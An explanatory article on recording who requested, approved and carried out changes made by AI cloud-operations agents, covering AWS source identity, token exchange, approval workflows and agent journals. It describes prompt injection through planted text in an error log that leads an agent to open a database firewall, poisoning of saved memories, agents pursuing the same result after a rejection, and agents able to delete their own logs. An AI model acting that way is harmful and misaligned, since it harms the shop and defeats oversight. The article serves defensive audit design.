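        "userName": "OpsAgentRole"
      },
      "sourceIdentity": "dana@shop.example"
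    }
  },
  "eventName": "ModifyDBInstance"
}
```

Searching the log for Dana now finds the resize, and the role's name still shows that the agent made the call. The permission check hasn't changed. `OpsAgentRole` is allowed to change databases and Dana isn't, so she is still using the agent's permissions.

The value stays the same for the whole session, as AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains. The server therefore can't use Dana's session for Ravi's next request without recording his change under her name. It needs at least one session per requester. This requires more calls to AWS, but it lets a responder block Dana's sessions without interrupting Ravi's.

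Source identity also carries over when a session assumes a second role, perhaps in another AWS account, but the second session gets a new session name. So if the agent's server already runs in a session with the source identity `ops-agent`, AWS will refuse its request to assume `OpsAgentRole` with Dana as the source identity, because the two values differ.

### What AWS checks about the name

A caller needs permission to set the field, and if the role's trust policy doesn't grant it, the attempt to assume the role fails. A company can also require the field, so that a server that leaves it blank gets no credentials. The trust policy can limit it to a list of accepted values.

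AWS doesn't control the value of the source identity. In one of its examples, a user may assume a role only if the source identity matches their username, which AWS knows because it has authenticated that user. When an agent's server assumes the role, AWS has authenticated only the server. If the trust policy lists all sixty engineers, the server can enter any of their names, and so can an attacker who takes it over. A bug that mixed up two conversations could put Ravi's name on Dana's resize, and the log entry would look normal.

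The server should therefore copy the requester's name from the chat login. If the language model supplies the name instead, somebody might be able to change the record by typing "I'm Ravi" into the chat or planting the same words in a log.

AWS also offers a stronger arrangement, in which the company's sign-in service writes Dana's source identity into a signed token. The agent's server presents the token by calling `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`, and AWS verifies the signature before issuing credentials. The server can't invent a name this way, although it could still misuse Dana's token until the token expires. The protection fails if the role's trust policy also lets the server assume the role the ordinary way with a name it chooses.

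A genuine identifier can still match several people. FinOps Agent's identifiers begin with `AIDA` for an individual IAM user and `AROA` for someone using a role. AWS gives each role one ID, however many people use it. CloudTrail's `principalId` distinguishes them by adding a colon and the session name, but a source identity can't contain a colon, so FinOps Agent probably uses the role's ID alone. If all sixty engineers reach AWS through one shared role, their entries would then carry the same value.

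AWS says the field identifies the individual user, which is true for people who have their own IAM users. But AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* tells customers to move staff from IAM users to IAM Identity Center, where people normally work through roles. Customers who follow that advice should test whether FinOps Agent's identifier can distinguish two colleagues before relying on it.

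CloudTrail doesn't capture source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a federated or workforce user. So if the agent's call triggers further work by an AWS service, the later log entries may lack Dana's name even though the first one has it.

### A token that names the user and the agent

Source identity is specific to AWS. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets one piece of software obtain a limited token for another system. RFC 8693, an extension from 2020, defines token exchange, in which software trades one token for another. For Dana's resize, the exchange would have three steps:

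1. The agent's server sends a token service Dana's sign-in token and a token that proves its own identity.
2. The token service checks both, and checks whether the company allows this agent to act for Dana.
3. It returns a new signed token that expires after a few minutes.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "cloud-gateway.shop.example",
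  "exp": 1791209220,
  "scope": "database.resize",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ops-agent"
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` (subject) field identifies the person the agent is working for, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. `aud` limits the token to one receiving system, and `exp` is the time the token expires, here 14:07. The receiving system verifies the signature, so the agent can't change either name.

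This is delegation. In impersonation, the token contains only Dana's identity, and the receiving system treats the agent as her. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) warns that systems often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own, so an innocent person can be blamed. South edited the paper for the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit behind a widely used sign-in standard. He thanks WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, for supporting his work on it.

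AWS won't accept a token from the shop's own token service in place of AWS credentials, so the agent can't resize anything with that token alone. South proposes a gateway that reads the new kind of token and exchanges it for whatever the older system accepts. At the shop, the gateway could verify the token, log both identities, and assume `OpsAgentRole` with Dana as the source identity. If only the gateway may assume that role, the agent's server can no longer set the name that appears in CloudTrail.

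AWS has built part of this into Bedrock AgentCore. The agent submits the user's sign-in token, and AgentCore verifies it and returns a token that identifies the agent and carries the user's details.

AWS also describes a version that customers can build with Cognito, its sign-in service for applications. In that version, `sub` identifies the agent and a custom field, `onBehalfOf`, identifies the user, whereas in the RFC 8693 token `sub` identifies the user. An investigator who searches only `sub` for Dana in both kinds of record would miss everything the Cognito-based agent did for her.

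### Chains of agents and unfinished standards

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single handoff from a person to an agent well but doesn't cover longer chains, in which one agent asks another to do part of the work. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors by nesting one `act` claim inside another, but the receiving system isn't supposed to base its access decision on those earlier actors.

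The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a token for tracking a request through a company's own systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that one service in the company issue a signed token when a request arrives. The token contains the subject, the purpose of the transaction and a unique identifier. Each internal system that handles the request passes on the same token and can check it independently.

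The token could then carry Dana's identity from the chat to the agent's server and on to the tool server, which in the database example received only the SQL text. No system outside the company's "trust domain" may accept the token, so the shop would still need source identity for the call to AWS. The transaction identifier in the draft's example is 36 characters long, so it would fit in an AWS session name and link the company's records to AWS's.

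*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the proposal to chains of agents. The user stays in `sub` and the first agent in `act` throughout, while a separate field records which agent is acting now and how many handoffs there have been. If Dana asked one agent and it asked another, the last token could identify all three. However, the token service copies `act` from the token the agent first obtained, and that token doesn't have to include `act`. If it doesn't, an agent might appear only in the separate field.

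Even a complete chain can be out of date. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent can continue delegated work after the agent that assigned it has changed its plan. Suppose Dana cancels the resize at 14:02:30, but the second agent doesn't find out and sends the call 11 seconds later. The log would correctly show that the work began with her, even though she no longer wanted it. South considers cancelling permission all the way down such a chain a largely unsolved problem.

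None of the three IETF drafts on this subject is a finished standard. The working group's last call for comments on the transaction tokens draft ended on 10 April 2026, and version 11 followed on 30 July. As of September, the group had reached consensus, was waiting for a write-up, and aimed to submit the draft to the IETF's approval body in December.

Raut's draft and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) are individual proposals that no working group has adopted. The latter covers using `act` when an agent works for someone across organisational boundaries. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. A company can already use RFC 8693, but if it builds on the newer drafts, it may have to change its software when they change.

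NIST, the US standards agency, was at an earlier stage when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed its work in April 2026. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity with five focus areas but no guidance on implementation, so a platform team couldn't configure an agent from it. Otsuka and colleagues still consider its direction sound. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, had also started an initiative on standards for agents in February.

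Guidance on agents increasingly includes a principle of traceable identity, which covers the agent, the person it acted for and the authorisation. Dana's new CloudTrail entry identifies her and the agent but doesn't show whether anyone authorised the resize.

### Google's delegation record, Entra's agent types and user-agent labels

On Google Cloud, one account can obtain a short-lived token for a service account and then act as that service account. Google calls this impersonation, but it is closer to what OAuth calls delegation, because the audit log can still show both identities. The service account appears as the main identity in the log entry, and the `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` field lists the account that obtained the token. Google fills in this field from credentials it has checked, so the agent can't insert a name of its choice.

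However, the log lists Dana only if she obtains the token with her own Google account. That requires permission to act as the agent's service account, which would also let her bypass the agent and use its full authority from her laptop. It is safer for the agent's server to obtain the token, but then the log lists the server's account. Google's record is reliable, but it often won't include the requester.

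Microsoft has added an `agentType` field to Entra's audit log as part of Entra Agent ID, its scheme for agent identities. The field is set to `agenticAppInstance` for a particular agent and `notAgentic` for an ordinary person or application. Another field, `blueprintId`, identifies the template an agent was created from, which helps if a company runs many copies of one agent and finds a fault in the template.

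An agent can also have its own user account, with the type `agentIDuser`. Entra logs that account's activity as user events, so a reader who skips the type field could mistake the agent for an employee. Software that reads the log through Microsoft's API receives the `agentIDuser` value only if its request includes a particular header, which older monitoring scripts probably don't send.

Entra's logs cover sign-ins and directory changes, but resizing an Azure database appears in the Activity Log instead. An agent can sign in as itself or with a user's delegated permissions. An investigator may be able to find the user behind a delegated sign-in by joining the logs, as Graeber did in the invoice example.

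CloudTrail also records a user agent, a label that the calling software sends to describe itself. In one of AWS's sample entries, the label lists the versions of the command-line tool, Python and Windows. A team can have its AI agent add a word like `ops-agent` to make the agent's calls easy to find. But AWS doesn't verify the label, and anyone with working credentials can copy it or leave it out. Google calls its equivalent field `callerSuppliedUserAgent`, which makes clear that the value comes from the caller. The label is a hint about which software made a call, and a missing label isn't evidence that a person made it.

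| Method | Who writes the identity | Who checks it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source identity from the agent's server | The server | AWS checks only that the server may set the field and, if the customer has listed accepted values, that the name is on the list | CloudTrail |
| Source identity from a sign-in token | The company's sign-in service | AWS, by verifying the signature | CloudTrail |
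| Token exchange | The token service | The system that receives the token | That system's log, if it keeps the fields |
| Transaction token | The company's transaction token service | Each internal system that handles the request | Internal logs |
| Google's delegation record | Google Cloud | Google Cloud, when an account obtains the token | Cloud Audit Logs |
| Entra agent type | Entra | Entra | Entra's audit and sign-in logs |
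| User-agent label | The calling software | Nobody | CloudTrail and Cloud Audit Logs |

### Whether the user's permissions should limit the agent

AWS's guidance for agents calls for a strict separation between agents and people. Each type of agent gets its own role with a recognisable name, such as `agent-role-` followed by the agent's name, and company-wide policies stop agents from assuming roles meant for staff. AWS's reasons are that an agent's actions can't be told apart from an employee's in the log if the agent works through the employee's account, and that a badly configured agent could gain all of that employee's permissions.

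Supporters of on-behalf-of designs worry more about the opposite problem, that a person gains all of the agent's permissions. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who receive its output. An agent with a completely separate account can violate this recommendation, as Dana's did when it resized a database she isn't allowed to change.

South and AWS both want the agent to remain identifiable separately from the user, and both want the user's identity to accompany the agent's request. AWS would carry that identity as fields in a token, so that the receiving system can apply the user's permissions. AWS objects to an agent inheriting a person's permissions, because that would add them to its own. Using Dana's permissions as a limit avoids this problem because it only takes permissions away.

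Here is how four arrangements would handle her request:

| Arrangement | Whose permissions count | Does the resize happen? | Identities on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role, with source identity blank | The agent's | Yes | The agent |
| Agent's role, with Dana as source identity | The agent's | Yes | The agent and Dana |
| Agent impersonates Dana | Dana's | No | Dana |
| Agent's role, with Dana as source identity and a check of her permissions | Both | No | The agent and Dana |

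The second arrangement gives the shop a much better record but leaves the excess power unchanged. FinOps Agent seems to work this way. Its calls run under the agent's role, so the stamped identifier records the user but doesn't by itself stop the agent from showing them costs that their own account couldn't read.

The last arrangement meets both aims, because the agent never holds Dana's credentials, Dana can't exceed her own permissions, and the record names both of them. It takes some work to set up on AWS, which doesn't look up Dana's permissions just because her name is in the source identity field. The platform team could write a policy that denies `ModifyDBInstance` unless the source identity is on a list of database administrators. Somebody would have to keep that list up to date, or an engineer who changed teams in May could still resize databases through the agent in October. The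 check also depends on the name being accurate, since a server that can enter any engineer's name can enter a database administrator's.

When a request passes through a gateway, the gateway can check the user's permissions instead. AWS suggests that it either read the token's fields directly or send the permission check to a separate policy service. If the gateway refuses the request, the refusal appears in the gateway's log and may never reach CloudTrail.

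Dana might still have a good reason to want the resize. Under the last arrangement, someone allowed to change the database would have to authorise it, which adds an approver to the record.

These designs all assume one requester. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that works for a group whose members have different permissions. Suppose Dana writes in a shared channel that checkout is slow, the agent suggests a larger database, and Ravi replies, "Yes, do it." The source identity field and `sub` each hold only one value. Ravi is probably the better choice for a permission check, since he agreed to the specific change, but an investigator would want to know about both. The team could put Ravi in the source identity and the task's identifier in the session name, and rely on the agent journal to show who else took part.

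### Scheduled work

A job that runs at three in the morning has no signed-in user whose token the agent could exchange. AWS advises that autonomous agents operate under their service identity alone. Raut's draft similarly puts the agent in `sub` and normally omits `act`. The resulting log entry is accurate, because nobody made a request at that moment, but it doesn't lead to the person who set up the job.

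A blank source identity could mean that a schedule started the agent or that the server failed to fill in the field. A team can avoid this ambiguity by always setting a value, such as `schedule-nightly-cleanup` or `alarm-orders-memory`, so that a blank field is a reliable sign of a fault. If the team also records who wrote and last changed each schedule and alarm, an investigator can trace the value to the schedule or alarm and then to a person.

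The token for a scheduled task could instead name the task's author, and the transaction token draft allows something similar. An internal system may request the token as itself or by impersonating a user it has chosen from the information available to it. It may identify that user in an unsigned statement, and the token service decides whether to accept it. According to Tulshibagwale and colleagues, the resulting token looks much the same as one that began with an outside request, apart from the details of the context.

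Suppose Dana writes a nightly clean-up task in March and leaves the shop in June. In September, the task deletes the wrong backups. With her name in `sub`, she would appear to have requested the deletion three months after she left. A company that uses this option should at least record in the token that a schedule started the transaction, so that nobody mistakes the task's author for a live requester.

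When an automation is created, FinOps Agent logs the event under the creator's identifier, which gives an investigator a starting point. AWS's description of the identifier field doesn't cover what happens when the automation runs weeks later, after the creator's session has ended.

Scheduled work also has no requester whose permissions can limit the agent. The company could store a long-lived token for the task's author, but a thief who got into the agent's server could steal it, and the task might fail when the author's account closes. South describes an alternative in which the agent sends an authorisation request to someone's phone and waits for an answer. That works for a clean-up task that can wait until morning, but if the orders database runs out of memory at 3 a.m., someone has to be awake to approve the fix.

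If scheduled tasks get a small fixed set of permissions instead, they need a named owner who is responsible for them. When that owner leaves, the company has to decide whether the task stops, passes to someone else or needs fresh authorisation. If the task runs under the agent's own account, that account keeps working after the owner leaves, so the company has to make this decision part of its process for departing staff.

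## Approving a change and recording the instruction behind it

With source identity filled in, the CloudTrail entry links the resize to Dana. It doesn't show whether she asked for a larger database or only complained that checkout was slow, or whether anyone agreed to the change before the agent made it. An approval step can record that someone agreed, and a stored copy of her message can show what she asked for.

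### How AWS DevOps Agent gets a change approved

Once a customer has registered the elevated role and turned on agent actions, every change follows the same sequence:

1. The agent investigates with its ordinary role and proposes a change. An operator (AWS's word for someone who uses the agent) tells it to go ahead.
2. The agent pauses and displays an approval request for a specific operation.
3. The operator approves or rejects it.
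4. After an approval, AWS issues temporary credentials for the elevated role, with a session policy that covers only the approved operation and resources.
5. The agent makes the call, and AWS checks it against both the role's policy and the session policy.

AWS allows the call only if both policies permit it, so a session policy can remove permissions but never add any. The first two rows of the table come from Takayama's August 2026 trial, and the third follows from how the two policies combine.

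| Operation | Role's policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a network route (`CreateRoute`) | Allows it | Allows it | Worked after approval |
| Add a firewall rule to a security group (`AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`) | Allows it | Can't include it, because it isn't on AWS's supported list | Blocked |
| Add a route, where the customer has written a narrower role policy without it | Doesn't allow it | Allows it | Would fail even after approval |

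This is one user's demonstration, based on a sample scenario that AWS publishes. It shows that the sequence worked for one operation and that the supported list blocked another. It doesn't test a plan with many steps or one that an attacker has influenced.

Blocking the firewall rule left Takayama's application broken, but the same restriction could protect other customers. In the earlier hijacking example, planted text led the shop's agent to open the orders database to an outside address. On AWS, that change would normally require the same blocked operation, so DevOps Agent couldn't have made it in August, even if somebody had approved it.

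AWS explains why the agent refuses some operations even when they are approved. AWS wants operators to delete resources with their own credentials, which also records the deletion in CloudTrail under the operator's account. The agent can't change permissions boundaries because they limit the agent itself. It can't pass a role to a service because it could then, for example, start a server with a more powerful role attached and act through that server.

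When the agent refuses to make a change, it explains why and, where possible, tells the operator how to make it by hand. If the agent's diagnosis was wrong, an operator who follows those instructions will make the agent's mistake under their own name.

### Whose name the approval adds

AWS says that CloudTrail can attribute every approval and action to the operator who approved it, though that operator isn't always the person who requested the change. Takayama was both requester and approver in the trial, but if Dana asked for a route and Ravi approved it, the log would identify Ravi, and an investigator would need the conversation to find Dana.

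The approval itself, which AWS calls an *ApprovalAction*, contains only the decision, three identifiers that connect it to the paused operation, and the label of the button the operator clicked. It has no field for the original requester or a reason. The sample labels include "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader". AWS doesn't define "broader" there, but the label suggests an operator can sometimes authorise more than the single change on the screen. An investigator would want to know which button Ravi clicked, but the label is weak evidence because it is optional and comes from the software he was using.

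AWS doesn't specify in its announcement which CloudTrail field connects a change to its approver. The source identity field would be suitable. A customer can find out which field AWS uses by approving a harmless change and reading the resulting entry.

### What an approver can judge from the screen

An approval shows that someone using Ravi's login clicked a button, but not that Ravi understood the change or knew what Dana wanted. If the screen contains only the agent's summary, "add a route to restore connectivity", he can check whether the summary sounds reasonable but not whether it matches the call.

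*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four kinds of approval screen. The first omits the operation's parameters, and the second shows them. The third adds the relevant policy and a chronological log of earlier actions. The fourth presents the same facts as the third but links earlier actions to their combined consequences. These links could matter when each step is harmless alone. For example, it may be fine to copy the orders database to a test server, or to give a contractor access to that server, but doing both gives the contractor access to the orders.

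An approver who sees the full command may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A cloud call that names a route table by its ID is also hard to judge unless the approval screen shows which systems use the route.

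Rejecting a proposal may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is useful if the person objected only to the method. But if Ravi rejects a firewall rule because outsiders shouldn't reach the database at all, the agent might next propose moving the database to a public network. He, or any colleague who took over from him, would have to recognise that the new proposal has the same result.

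### How often people catch a dangerous action

The available measurements come from coding agents rather than cloud operations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful reviewers would also approve 97% if only 3% of the prompts deserved refusal, so the rate alone doesn't show that review is poor.

In a test with known dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax, which reported on Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

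Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. But the decline during a session fits other research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, and practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing agents' records because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

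If the shop's approvers did no better than Anthropic's testers, and the agent proposed ten harmful changes in a year, the approvers would stop one or two. Requiring a second approver would raise the share caught from 13.6% to only about 25% (1 − 0.864²), assuming the two worked independently. The second might add even less, since both would be reading the same summary from the agent.

These figures may be too pessimistic for cloud changes, which are less frequent than coding commands and look more serious. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, many times the rejection rate for individual prompts. Some of those users probably wanted a different approach, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more carefully than another request to run a command. Asking for approval only when a change could do real damage would probably improve each review.

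In the file-damage study, failures in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports. Users had allowed actions to run without individual approval in 80 reports, and the approval prompt didn't give them enough information in 31, with some reports in both groups. The study included only reports of damage, so it shows how approval fails but can't show how often.

A session policy works the same way on the fiftieth change as on the first, so it's a useful backstop when the approver is tired. But it enforces whatever the approver accepted, so if Ravi approves the wrong route, the policy permits it.

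### The AWS and Azure journals compared

Each product also keeps an agent journal. On Azure, the journal is an event log in Application Insights, a monitoring service in the customer's own Azure subscription. The conversations are stored separately.

| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Reasoning steps, actions, and messages from the Investigation page | Nine types of event, including tool inputs and outputs, Azure commands and approval decisions |
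| Is the requester named? | An entry can refer to a user, but doesn't have to | No user among the fields common to all events; the conversation may supply one |
| Who can alter it? | Not the agent, according to AWS | Depends on who has rights over the customer's Application Insights resource |
| How long is it kept? | AWS's security page gives no period | Events: depends on the customer's settings. Conversations: until somebody deletes them |
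| Identifier shared with the cloud audit log? | None documented for calls that change a resource | None documented |

AWS's format is better suited to naming people. AWS's *JournalRecord* requires every entry to have a time, content and an execution ID, which identifies one run of the agent, but naming the user is optional. *UserReference* gives the user's ID and whether it comes from IAM, Identity Center or an outside sign-in service. Naming a user on each entry is useful because several people can direct one run. Since August, operators have been able to message a running investigation, so an alarm could start one at 14:00 and Dana could redirect it at 14:10.

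Finding the journal record behind a log entry is harder, because AWS's *ListJournalRecords* request requires an execution ID and has no filter for user, time or changed resource. An investigator who starts with a CloudTrail entry must first work out which execution it came from, perhaps by matching times.

Microsoft attaches a `TraceId` to each event, so an investigator can follow one request from the user's message through the tool calls to the reply. Events for language model calls record which model ran and how much text it processed, but their documented fields don't include the text itself. Microsoft also doesn't list the fields of an approval event, so a customer who needs the approver's name can inspect a real event to see whether it's included.

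Azure customers should also check whether the agent could delete its own log. Even a Reader-level agent gets the Monitoring Contributor role across the subscription, and that role appears to cover changes to Application Insights resources. Sending a copy of the events to a subscription the agent can't reach would avoid the problem.

### Gaps in a journal that the agent can't edit

The agent can't edit the journal that AWS keeps, but the journal may be incomplete. For example, it doesn't include calls made with stolen credentials.

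It is also unclear whether the journal covers chat. AWS's June description covers investigations and prevention work, including messages from the Investigation page, but Takayama requested both changes through chat. AWS has treated chats and journals differently before. When the product left preview, AWS made on-demand chats from before 30 March 2026 inaccessible but kept the investigation journals. Customers should therefore check that a change requested in chat leaves a journal entry containing the original message.

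The recorded reasoning is generated text too, so it may leave out the log line that actually influenced the decision.

A company can look for missing actions by comparing the journal with CloudTrail. AWS returns a request ID with each response, and CloudTrail normally records the same ID. If the agent's software saves that ID with each tool call, an investigator can match the two records exactly, without comparing timestamps.

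### One identifier, one credential and one signed record per task

A company that builds its own agent can connect the request, the approval and the call from the start. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind for payments, in which an approval applies to one exact transaction and becomes invalid if the transaction is altered. This idea also suits cloud changes. The paper was written by employees of ChainIT, which sells the system, and it presents an architecture rather than test results.

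The design relies on a digest, a short value computed from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text gives a different digest. For Dana's resize, with a database administrator called Lena as the approver, it could work like this:

1. A record service, separate from the agent, receives Dana's message with her verified login. It creates the identifier `task-2c90d4` and stores her exact words.
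2. The agent investigates with read-only access and proposes a call.
3. The record service writes the call in a fixed format and computes its digest. It shows Lena the call beside Dana's original message.
4. Lena approves. The record service adds her decision and signs the whole record with a key that the agent can't use.
5. A gateway checks the signature and recomputes the digest from the call it is about to send. If they match, it assumes `OpsAgentRole` with the task identifier as the session name, Dana as the source identity and a session policy for this operation.
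6. The gateway makes the call, discards the credentials and adds AWS's request ID to the record.

The signed record might contain:

```json
{
  "task": "task-2c90d4",
  "requester": "dana@shop.example",
  "message": "The orders database is short of memory, please move it up a size.",
  "call": {
    "operation": "ModifyDBInstance",
    "database": "orders-prod",
    "size": "db.r6g.2xlarge"
  },
  "callDigest": "sha256:9f1c...",
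  "approver": "lena@shop.example",
  "approvedAt": "2026-10-05T14:02:05Z"
}
```

An investigator who finds `task-2c90d4` in CloudTrail can look up this record and read what Dana asked for, what Lena saw and whether the two agree.

The gateway is necessary because AWS doesn't check the digest. A session policy can limit the agent to changing `orders-prod`, but it can't always control every parameter, such as the machine size. AWS's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes and work repeatedly until they expire, whereas Blackburn and colleagues propose a credential that works once. If the gateway keeps the credentials and makes the call itself, the agent can't repeat or alter the call.

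Azure SRE Agent has part of this design. Microsoft says a separate service manages the agent's credentials and issues a single-use token for each tool call. But the managed identity's token lasts about an hour, and Azure's log records that identity rather than the task.

A valid signature shows that the record hasn't changed since the service signed it, but not that Dana typed the message, since a thief with her chat login would get a valid record too. The service can reveal deletions by putting the digest of each record in the next one, so that removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. Somebody could still delete the most recent records unnoticed unless the company keeps the latest digest somewhere else.

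The design adds delay and another service that can fail. If the record service is down during an outage, the agent can't make repairs. The company would need another way to make emergency repairs, preferably by having an engineer use their own account.

### An injected instruction in the record

Suppose the shop had this system when Dana asked why checkout was slow and the agent read the planted text. The record of that task would contain:

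| Entry | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Request | Dana's genuine question |
| Material the agent read | An error log quoting a website visitor, who wrote that checkout needs access from a particular internet address |
| Diagnosis | A plausible explanation that a firewall rule is blocking checkout |
| Approval | Lena's genuine approval of a new rule |
| Call | The firewall change that Lena approved |

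Every signature would be valid and every digest would match. The attacker has no account at the shop, so no entry would name them. The attack would show only in the material the agent read. If the shop kept just the request, the approval and the call, an investigator might conclude that the agent had made a mistake and Lena had missed it.

Microsoft's two descriptions of what it keeps seem to conflict. Its event log includes the output of each tool call, but according to its security overview, the agent holds raw query results in memory and never writes them to permanent storage. The overview may apply only to a narrower kind of data, but a customer should run a log query through the agent and check whether the result appears in Application Insights. If it doesn't, the planted text might survive only in the original application log, which could have a short retention period.

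When an agent saves what it learns from past work, an attack can cause damage long after it happens. AWS DevOps Agent stores memories of recurring causes, and Azure SRE Agent saves summaries of symptoms and successful fixes. If planted text produced a false diagnosis in March and the product saved it, the agent might propose the attacker's fix again in October without reading any planted text. An investigator would need to trace the October proposal to the saved memory, and the memory to the March investigation. AWS logs changes that people or programs make to memories through its interface, but the logs may not include memories the agent saves during its own work.

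An investigator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the journal exposes the assistant to the same planted text. Pandey and Bhujang's experiments show how easily such text can distort a summary.

### Privacy and storage

A full record of what the agent read would copy much of the shop's logs, possibly including customers' names, addresses and order details. AWS says that DevOps Agent doesn't filter personal information out of its summaries and chat replies, and recommends removing it from logs before storing them. CloudTrail can also record sensitive information. If a program sends a field that isn't part of the DevOps Agent interface, CloudTrail records its contents exactly as sent, so AWS warns against putting passwords in such fields.

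Storage is a smaller problem. In one of Microsoft's sample events, a single language model call had 29,828 input tokens, or about 120 kilobytes at roughly four characters a token. An agent that ran 30 tasks an hour, with 20 such calls in each, would process about 1.7 gigabytes a day. Most of that would be earlier text repeated in later calls, so storing each piece once would take much less space. Signed request records of two kilobytes each, one per task, would total less than 1.5 megabytes a day.

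Choosing how long to keep these records is harder. CloudWatch investigations, a separate AWS troubleshooting feature, deletes a closed investigation after 7 to 90 days, depending on the customer's setting. PCI DSS requires audit logs to be kept for a year, so a log entry could easily outlast the record that explains it.

The shop could keep requests, approvals and calls for as long as it keeps its CloudTrail logs. After 90 days, it could delete the material the agent read, to limit the personal data in the record. If somebody noticed in the fourth month that 400 orders had the wrong tax rate, the shop could still find Dana's message and the SQL that the agent ran, but might not be able to tell whether planted text had influenced the agent.
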